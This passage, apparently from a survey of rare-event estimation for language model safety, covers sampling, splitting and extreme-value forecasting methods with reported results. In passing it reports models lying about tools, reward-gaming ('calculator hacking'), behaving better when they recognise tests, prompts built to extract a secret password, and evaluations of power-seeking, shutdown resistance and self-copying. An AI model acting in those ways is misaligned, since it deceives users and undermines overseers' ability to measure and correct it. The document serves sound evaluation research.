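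One method trains a separate comparison model for each event, with a penalty that limits how far it departs from the target model. In tests on 50-token continuations by GPT-2, for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the trained comparison model needed about 1,100 replies for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. Counting training as well reduces the saving from about 84,000-fold to about 950-fold.

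Training is wasteful when the event isn't very rare. The next table covers events in which three chosen tokens appear in a given order within ten tokens of text generated by GPT-2.

| Probability of the event | Replies needed by direct sampling | Replies needed after training | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| About 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
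| About 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| About 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| About 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

A saving below 1 means that direct sampling was more efficient. For the first event, it was about 59 times more efficient. The gains also shrank when the three tokens could appear in any order, because the comparison model then had to cover more ways for the event to happen. For one such event, with a probability of about 1 in 270,000, the saving was 11-fold.

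Accuracy to within a factor of ten is a loose standard. If the estimate is one in a million, the true rate could be anywhere from one in ten million to one in 100,000, or 100 to 10,000 failures in a billion replies. That may be enough to decide whether a risk deserves attention, but not to confirm that a change to the model halved the rate.

It is also uncertain how well the method would work for real harms. A token's presence is easy to train on because the model's own probability for that token shows at every step whether training is moving in the right direction. For a complex failure, such as an AI agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, Yang and colleagues suggest training on a simpler event that the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command. If that event covers only some of the ways the failure can happen, the comparison model may neglect the others,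 and the estimate will usually be too low.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *tₘ* are increasing severity thresholds, then

P(X > *tₘ*) = P(X > *t*₁) × P(X > *t*₂ | X > *t*₁) × … × P(X > *tₘ* | X > *tₘ*₋₁)

Suppose a tester sets six thresholds so that one case in ten passes the first, and one in ten of the cases that pass each threshold also passes the next. The probability of passing all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The tester starts with 1,000 random cases and keeps the 100 most severe. The tester then makes small random changes to these 100 to produce 900 new cases, accepting a change only if the result is still above the threshold. All 1,000 cases now pass the first threshold, and the tester repeats the process for the next one.

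This takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 cases. If all the cases at each stage were independent, the relative standard error would be about 23%, and direct sampling would need more than 18 million cases to match it. In practice, cases descended from the same survivor resemble each other, which increases the error. The random changes must also preserve the original distribution above each threshold, or the product will describe a different distribution.

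Splitting needs a graded score, because a yes-or-no label has no intermediate thresholds. It works best when severe cases develop from moderately severe ones. If the worst replies are unlike anything in the 90th percentile, the tester can discard the cases that would have led to them.

### Splitting a reply while the model writes it

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a form of splitting that physicists developed in the 1990s to simulate proteins binding to each other. The method needs no comparison model because the target model writes all the text.

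The tester starts many replies to the same prompt and pauses them at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the software groups the partial replies by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies some replies and drops others so that the groups are about equal in size, and adjusts the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

Suppose 1,000 partial replies each have a weight of 0.001, and only ten look likely to become harmful. The software replaces them with 500 replies from the harmless-looking group, which share a weight of 0.99, and 500 from the harmful-looking group, which share a weight of 0.01, or 0.00002 each. If five of the harmful-looking replies turn out harmful and none of the others do, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 ordinary replies, the smallest possible estimate above zero is one in 1,000.

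The estimate is right on average however the software forms the groups, but a poor guess about which replies will become harmful can make it much less precise. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of grouping on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, using 14,336 samples per run. The rare event was a toxic continuation, which direct sampling had found at a rate of about one in 81,000.

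| Way of grouping partial replies | Average estimate per million | Saving compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| By internal activations, then by toxicity score | 12.9 | 2.16 times |
| By toxicity score throughout | 18.6 | 0.38 times |
| At random | 21.4 | 0.18 times |

Grouping by toxicity score alone did worse than direct sampling, probably because the opening words of a story are a poor guide to whether it will turn toxic. For the early checkpoints, the best version used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. It saved only about half the samples, and its estimates varied from run to run by more than the rate itself, so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

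Liu and colleagues also ran the method of Angell and colleagues on this prompt. Based on the spread of its estimates, it too was less efficient than direct sampling (about 0.6 times as efficient). Liu and colleagues rank the methods by how close their average estimates came to the reference, but the reference of 12.4 per million comes from only 13 toxic stories among about a million. Its standard error is about 28%, too large to show that a method 1% away from it is more accurate than one 10% away.

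They then tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, where harm was much more common. The reference rates for three of the requests were 3.8%, 2.6% and 0.25%, and each run used 1,024 samples. The estimates varied between runs by about 20%, 20% and 27% of the reference rate. Direct sampling with the same number of replies would vary by about 16%, 19% and 62%, so the method helped only with the rarest of the three.

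Weighted Ensemble's clearest advantage appears when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues generated stories using a strict toxicity threshold, then reused them to estimate how often stories passed a looser one. The importance-sampling method's error rose from 3% to 58% because its comparison model was designed for the strict threshold and seldom produced the newly included stories. With the best grouping methods, Weighted Ensemble's estimate stayed within about 2% of the reference at the loosest threshold.

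### When the rare thing is the prompt

All the methods so far hold the prompt fixed and study rare harmful replies. A second group of studies draws prompts at random and holds the reply to each one fixed.

Wu and Hilton set the pattern for this work in 2024 by drawing strings of random tokens from several simple distributions and asking how often a small language model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated these tests on models with one, two and four layers, using tokens whose probability of being ranked first was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton had measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution.

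Two of Wu and Hilton's methods apply importance sampling to the prompts. They search for inputs that make the chosen token more likely, then reweight the results. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no input that produces the token, so the estimate is zero.

A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's activation for each prompt into two parts, one related to the chosen token and one containing the rest. It then combines the first part from one prompt with the second part from another, so a thousand prompts give a million combinations. The method would be accurate if the two parts were independent, but its estimates were too high in tests by Parulekar and Liu, especially for the rarest tokens.

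Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, applies splitting to the model's activations. The severity score is the model's score for the chosen token minus its highest score for any other token. This difference is negative for almost every input, and the method raises the threshold in stages to zero, where the chosen token ranks first. Small random changes are easier to make to activations than to text because activations are continuous numbers. The method fits a simple distribution to activations from ordinary inputs and uses it to keep the changed activations realistic.

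GA-AMLS avoided most of the zero estimates and was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. The better method depends on which errors matter more. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better under a scoring rule they designed for rare events, which penalises underestimates much more heavily, because it mostly overestimated.

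These results are weak evidence about full-sized models because the largest model tested had four layers, the inputs were random tokens, and the rare event was a single output token. Some of the activations that GA-AMLS reaches may not correspond to any real text. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest events, since 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, which gives a standard error of about 48%.

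### Very long replies from commercial models

Eshra and colleagues applied splitting to complete replies, using only prompts and outputs. Their method, RareTrap, starts with 200 random numbers, which a fixed formula converts into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a separate language model. Small changes to the numbers usually produce related prompts, so the method can search for severe cases in stages without editing text directly.

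They measured overlong replies, usually defined as at least 20,000 tokens, and extreme repetition, in which nearly all the short sequences in a reply are duplicates. Neither behaviour is harmful in the way that dangerous advice is.

Testing of each model began with 200 prompts. If at least 20 produced the behaviour, testing stopped and the direct estimate was used, which happened in 16 of 40 tests on open models. Otherwise, the sample was extended to 1,000 prompts and splitting began, with the most severe tenth kept at each stage.

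With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a medium reasoning setting, a tenth of the first 1,000 prompts produced replies of at least 492 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. In the final set, about 233 of 1,000 replies reached the 6,000-token target, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about one in 4,300. The estimate used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of direct samples would on average have produced fewer than one such reply.

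| Model and reasoning setting | Target length in tokens | Estimated probability | Prompts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 | 0.023% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 | 1.3% | 1,900 |

The models' reasoning settings differ, and a higher setting encourages a model to write more before it answers, so the table doesn't show that one company's model is safer. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so the estimates describe the model and its filter together. These two models also sampled their replies randomly, while the open models used greedy decoding.

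Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four settings, two for length and two for repetition. In each, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only within the range these comparisons cover. Their smallest estimate is about one in 4,300, so the study doesn't show how well the method works at one in a million. Ties also cause error because many replies stop at exactly the same length limit, and the method has no rule for dividing them at a threshold.

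### Access and evidence

The methods that reach the lowest probabilities need the most access to the model, and their tests used the simplest events.

| Study | What varies | Access needed | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Model weights | 10,000 direct samples per prompt |
| Yang and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Model weights, with new training for each event | Calculated token probabilities, down to one in a billion |
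| Liu and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Ability to continue partial replies, plus activations for the best version | About a million direct samples for stories, 10,000 for harmful requests |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompts | Activations | 4.3 billion direct samples per prompt distribution |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | Prompts and replies only | Direct sampling in four settings |

A developer can use any of these methods on its own models. An outside tester of a commercial model can usually see only prompts and replies, and RareTrap is the only method that works with that access alone. For harms that a judge must identify, no study in the table has confirmed an estimate as low as one in a million. Confirming such an estimate directly for even one prompt would take about 100 million replies, and the judge would have to score them all.

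The judge would also have to be extremely accurate, because these methods estimate how often it flags a reply, and false alarms could easily outnumber harm this rare. Yang et al. and Parulekar and Liu avoided this problem in their main tests by choosing events that software can verify exactly, such as the presence of a token.

### The same model under different prompts

RareTrap's results show that the probability of a rare event can depend strongly on the source of the prompts. Eshra and colleagues tested two recent open models with prompts built from the vocabularies of two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

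| Behaviour | Source of prompts | Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20,000 tokens | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.13% | 7.2% |
| At least 20,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.67% | 8.6% |
| Extreme repetition | Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Extreme repetition | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.61% | 0.088% |

The two models have almost the same rate of extreme repetition with the first source of prompts, but with the second, Nemotron's rate is seven times as high as Qwen's. Changing the source changes Qwen3.8-27B's rate by a factor of 56. The largest difference in the study was a factor of about 59, for the length of replies from another Nemotron model. Eshra and colleagues describe the effect as up to two orders of magnitude, which rounds 59 up to 100.

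In another test with that second Nemotron model, even changing only the formula that turns random numbers into tokens, with the same vocabulary and random numbers, raised the median reply length from 592 tokens to the limit of 20,003. Each of these figures therefore applies only to a model combined with one set of prompts, though a developer could still use the same set to check whether a change to the model has made the behaviour rarer.

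An estimate for a fixed prompt can also miss harm that appears when the request is reworded. In the paraphrase experiment by Angell and colleagues, Phi-4 almost never answered one request in its original wording but answered the worst paraphrase an estimated 19% of the time. If users chose each of the 25 paraphrases equally often, the overall rate would be at least 0.19/25, or about one in 130. A tester who picked a paraphrase at random each time would then have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer within about 400 ordinary samples. The overall rate depends almost entirely on the paraphrases that fail often and on how many people use them, so measuring the original wording more precisely would hardly change the estimate.

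## Can a small test forecast a large deployment?

Much of a model's risk can come from the few prompts most likely to elicit harmful output, and a large deployment will probably include riskier prompts than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much riskier they will be by extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation instead replays real conversations with a new model and counts the failures.

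### From a thousand prompts to a million

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same prompt distribution, so the deployment differs only in size. Their method has four steps:

1. The tester estimates the elicitation probability *p* of each of *m* test prompts.
2. The tester converts each probability into an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score, and the score has no upper limit even though *p* can't exceed 1.
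3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. The highest gets a share of 1/(*m* + 1), the second highest 2/(*m* + 1), and so on. A straight line then relates the scores to the logarithms of these shares: log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.
4. For a deployment of *n* prompts, the tester reads off the score that one prompt in *n* should exceed, ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and converts it back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

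Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and on the fitted line one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The scores for these two points are −2.220 and −1.933, so the score rises by about 0.288 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Score on the line | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.220 | 0.01% |
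| 1,000 | −1.933 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.645 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.357 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.070 | 5.4% |

With one reply per prompt, this test would probably contain no harmful replies, yet the line gives a forecast for a deployment a thousand times larger. The forecast is sensitive to the points that determine the line. If the probability at one in 1,000 were 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for a million prompts would fall from 5.4% to 1.4%.

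The same line gives three kinds of forecast. Worst-query risk, shown in the table, is the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability passes a threshold, which in this example is about one in 6.6 million for a threshold of 10%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers every prompt once:

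aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If 10,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### Why the tail might be straight

The justification for the line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions once it has been suitably rescaled. One family arises from power-law tails and another from quantities with an upper limit. The third, the Gumbel distribution, has the form

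P(highest score ≤ *x*) = exp(−exp(−(*x* − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When *x* is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε for tiny ε. The logarithm of the probability of exceeding *x* is then about −(*x* − μ)/β, which is a straight line in *x*. If the maximums of large groups of prompts follow a Gumbel distribution, the tail of the individual scores has the same straight shape.

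The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues argue for this by analogy with training. As developers use more computation to train a language model, the logarithm of its average error tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of the computation. Drawing more prompts and keeping the most effective one is also a crude form of optimisation, so the best prompt's −log *p* might fall in the same way. The analogy makes a straight line plausible, but whether to use it depends on how well it predicts.

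### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues divided these prompts into tests of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

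To make checking practical, they usually measured the probability that a model would write one particular sentence containing the harmful information, which they could calculate without having it write any replies. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of one key word in that sentence. A second set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under these prompts, and the harmful option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

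The comparison method, called log-normal, fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
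| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line did better in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. For dangerous information, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average to bring the average error to 1.7. These large misses involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute difference between forecast and truth was below 0.02. Larger tests gave better forecasts. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

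Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it because it gives developers false reassurance. The line underestimated the worst-query risk for dangerous information 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

In the most realistic experiment, which was also the smallest, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote at least 100 replies to each prompt, and Jones and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained a key word anywhere. When the line was used to forecast from tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to deployments of at most 10,000, it was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the test gave an error factor of about 3. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

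The results on misaligned choices were less one-sided than the table suggests. When no system prompt in the test raised the probability of the harmful choice above 50%, the average absolute error was 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the log-normal method. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the log-normal method had a slightly lower absolute error than the line (0.056 versus 0.073).

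Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to forecast the worst elicitation probability among unseen prompts. They used their importance-sampling estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests to forecast the worst probability among the other 70%. The forecasts were close to the truth, but the second group was only about 2.3 times the size of the first.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would require running a billion prompts. They expect the method to extend to real deployments, since each further tenfold increase is only a short step on a logarithmic axis. But forecasting a billion prompts from 1,000 is a millionfold increase, and the experiments don't show whether the tail stays straight that far out.

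### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically where the line goes wrong. They divide the error in the forecast of the worst score into three parts:

forecast − actual worst score ≈ rank error + curvature error − gap from missing kinds of prompt

Rank error arises because the tester doesn't know how rare the top test scores are. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the method treats the highest score as a one-in-1,000 event. Its true rarity varies from test to test and, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,800. The error is much smaller for the tenth-highest score, which the method treats as one in 100 when it is about one in 105. The method therefore plots the top score at too few prompts, which makes the fitted line too steep.

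This makes the forecast too high on average, even if the tail is perfectly straight. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that the bias is equivalent to overstating the deployment's size by a factor of about 4.6. In the example with 1,000 test prompts, if the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 2.1%, the actual worst case would typically be about 0.9%. A different rule for assigning shares to the top scores can remove the bias, but the random error remains.

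Curvature error makes the forecast too high if scores grow more slowly than the line as prompts become rarer, and too low if they grow faster. Even some distributions in the Gumbel family, such as the normal distribution, have tails that straighten only gradually, so a test may be too small to reach the straight part. Forecasts can also be wrong when scores have a ceiling. When Schwarzer and Niekum scored conversations for toxicity with Detoxify, forecasts from 5,000 cases to 50,000 were too high by about three times the expected rank bias. The line kept rising while the actual scores levelled off near their maximum.

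The third source of error is the most dangerous because it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a kind that elicits harm 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of a million will contain about ten. The line from the earlier example would give a forecast worst-query risk of 5.4% when the true figure was 90%. If common prompts carry no information about the rare kind, no method of drawing the line can correct the forecast.

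Real prompts can produce large underestimates too. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured how likely a model's reply was to begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is a minor harm, but the result shows that the method's usual tendency to overestimate can't be relied on as a safety margin.

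### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line fits it better. Their forecastability loss is a measure of forecast error that a developer minimises during training. At each step, the training program randomly divides a pool of prompts into a small fit set, which stands in for the test, and a large deployment set. It draws the line from the fit set and compares it with the deployment scores that are rarer than anything in the fit set:

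forecastability loss = Σ *wⱼ* × (forecast scoreⱼ − actual scoreⱼ)²

The weights *wⱼ* give each tenfold range of deployment sizes about equal importance. The program then adjusts the model to reduce this loss. It divides the prompts again at every step because when the division was fixed, the model learned to raise the scores of the specific prompts in the fit set, which improved the forecast only for that division.

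A model could also make its forecasts accurate by failing everywhere. To discourage this, Schwarzer and Niekum use an "improving-only mask", which discards any adjustment that would make a prompt's score riskier. They also penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

One test of the loss used a password game. The system prompt for Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, contained a secret word and an instruction never to reveal it. The risk score was based on the probability that the word would be the next token. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the word, but 0.3% were much stronger attacks optimised by a computer search. Each fit set had 44 prompts and each deployment set had 891, so the fit set usually contained none of the strong attacks, while the deployment set usually contained some. The final check used passwords that had not appeared in training.

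Forecastability training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training directly on low risk and correcting the forecasts without changing the model each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. With forecastability training, the typical error in forecasting the worst leak probability fell from a factor of more than 50 to a factor of about 2.

This accuracy had little practical value in the game itself, because both kinds of training lowered the worst leak probability by about 40 powers of ten, and a developer doesn't need a precise forecast of a number that small. Forecastability training had a clearer advantage on ordinary prompts, where it changed the model's token probabilities over a hundred times less, by a standard measure. The gain in forecast accuracy was much smaller in three runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, where the squared error fell by a factor of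 only about 1.4, partly because the original forecasts were better.

The second experiment used a program that moves through an 8 × 8 grid towards a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, and the rest had none. The risk score was regret, the difference between the best possible result on a layout and the program's expected result. With 96 layouts in the fit set and 1,920 in the deployment set, there was about an 82% chance that traps would appear only in deployment.

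| Training | Reduction in squared forecast error | Reduction after correcting the forecast | Reduction in worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecastability loss | 14 times | 52 times | 3.5 times |
| Direct training for better results | 15 times | 26 times | 2.6 times |

Forecasts were about equally accurate after ordinary training and forecastability training, until Schwarzer and Niekum applied a simple correction learned from the training layouts. The program's worst result improved more under the forecastability loss, probably because the mask left the program few ways to reduce forecast error except by handling the trapped layouts better.

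In both experiments, the training pool contained the same rare kind of case as the final check. A developer who has never seen a kind of failure can't include it in the pool, so these results don't show that the loss would help with failures missing from both training and the test. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a more natural case, a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error by a median factor of 3.3.

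### Replaying real conversations

Deployment Simulation avoids extrapolation by testing the new model on a very large random sample of the previous model's conversations. An automated audit searches the new model's replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed graders measure how often the known kinds occur, which gives the forecast rate. After release, the same graders measure the rate in real traffic, so the developer can check every forecast.

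Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's standard tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison used their 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard tests.

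These percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the standard tests 7. Three of the standard tests' six errors were for extremist content, where no model had produced a failure, so the tests could not predict a change in either direction. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the standard tests 16.

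OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in the forecast rates. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much worse, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | Previous model's actual rate | Simulated forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
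| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming no change from the previous model would have been more accurate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall by the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These categories matter most for a release decision, but a developer can't be sure which they are until after the release.

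The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, such as in how tools behaved. Williams and colleagues isolated this effect by having GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

More realistic software wouldn't make it possible to measure rates below about one in 200,000 messages, and new kinds of misbehaviour must be even more common to be found. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new behaviours more common than about one in 35,000, assuming the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour just below that threshold could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies. For rarer failures, the researchers suggest oversampling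 risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as in importance sampling.

### When the deployment behaves differently

Both kinds of forecast assume that future prompts will resemble past ones. In OpenAI's traffic, misbehaviour rates typically changed more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to system prompts during the deployments may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest replaying the most recent conversations available.

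Replaying WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts picked the better of two models about 64% of the time, so an outside auditor could learn something from old public conversations. Neither set of conversations can represent uses that a new model makes possible, such as tasks that people never gave to its predecessors because they were too difficult.

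The line's forecasts are less reliable when attackers learn from their failures. Jones and colleagues drew their prompts independently, but a real attacker can take a prompt that almost worked and improve it. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker might reach a prompt that independent sampling would produce only once in a billion tries, so the number of prompts would no longer indicate how bad the worst one was likely to be. Deployment Simulation includes the attacks that people tried on the old model, but it can't show how those people would respond to the new model's replies. It also simulates only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned overall rates of misbehaviour, not determined attackers.

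A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The measured elicitation probabilities would then be too low, and so would the points from which the line is extrapolated. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In alignment tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. These figures suggest that replayed conversations give a model few clues that it is being tested, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

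Realism is harder for AI agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. A developer can't safely let an untested model act on live systems, so another language model has to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge mistakenly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

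## How does a model learn a quantile instead of an average?

Tests and forecasts measure the tail of a model without changing it. A model is trained to minimize a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions, and quantile-based training changes that loss. A predictor of harm scores usually trains on squared error and so learns the average score for each kind of reply, but with a different loss it learns a quantile.

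### The pinball loss

The pinball loss penalises guesses that are too low and guesses that are too high at different rates. If *y* is the actual score, *q* the prediction and *u* the level of the quantile, then

loss = *u* × (*y* − *q*) when *y* ≥ *q*

loss = (1 − *u*) × (*q* − *y*) when *y* < *q*

At the 85% level, the loss is 0.85 per unit of error when a prediction is too low and 0.15 per unit when it is too high. Suppose seven of ten replies score 0, the other three score 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and the predictor can't tell the ten apart, so it must give them all the same prediction.

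| Prediction | Total pinball loss at the 85% level | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 1.400 |
| 0.18 (the mean) | 1.26 | 1.076 |
| 0.2 | 1.23 | 1.080 |
| 0.6 | 1.03 | 2.840 |
| 1.0 | 1.23 | 7.800 |

A prediction of 0.6 has a loss of 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 on each of the seven zeros, 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 on the score of 0.2, 0 on the score of 0.6 and 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34 on the score of 1.0, for a total of 1.03. No other prediction has a lower total, and 0.6 is the 85% quantile of the ten scores.

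To see why the minimum falls at a quantile, raise the prediction by a tiny amount *d*. Each score below the prediction adds (1 − *u*)*d* to the total, and each score above it removes *ud*. With a share F of the scores below, the average loss changes by

(1 − *u*)F*d* − *u*(1 − F)*d* = (F − *u*)*d*

As the prediction rises, the loss therefore falls while fewer than a share *u* of the scores lie below it, and rises once more than that share do. Between 0.2 and 0.6, eight of the ten scores are below the prediction, so raising it reduces the loss. Beyond 0.6, nine are below, so raising it further increases the loss. At the 90% level, however, the loss is constant between 0.6 and 1.0 because exactly 90% of the scores lie below the prediction, so any prediction in that range is equally good.

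Squared error is smallest when the prediction is the mean, where the total distance to the scores above equals the total distance to the scores below. The prediction that minimizes pinball loss depends instead on how many scores lie on each side of it. If the top score were 10 instead of 1.0, the mean would rise from 0.18 to 1.08, but the best pinball prediction would still be 0.6.

*Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended this minimisation from a single number to a linear formula, so the predicted quantile could depend on the inputs. At the 50% level, the two penalty rates are equal and the method minimises absolute error, which gives the median. Neural networks can use the same loss. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke, 2026) started with a network that estimates tree heights from satellite images and had been trained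 with a compromise between squared and absolute error. Its estimates were above the measured height 58% of the time. Retraining its final layers with the pinball loss at the 50% level reduced this share to 50% and left the average error at 1.90 metres.

The share of outcomes at or below a predicted quantile is its coverage, and small errors in coverage matter more in the tail. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a smoothed pinball loss to fit the 98% quantile of benchmark scores as a function of training compute. Coverage on later models stayed within two percentage points of the target on four of six benchmarks. The tail above a 98% quantile is only two points wide, so a two-point error could double it or empty it. On difficult maths, later models beat the earliest curve more than the expected 2% of the time,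 because the best attainable scores kept rising. A predicted quantile of harm would go out of date in the same way if users or models changed.

### The trouble with yes-or-no labels

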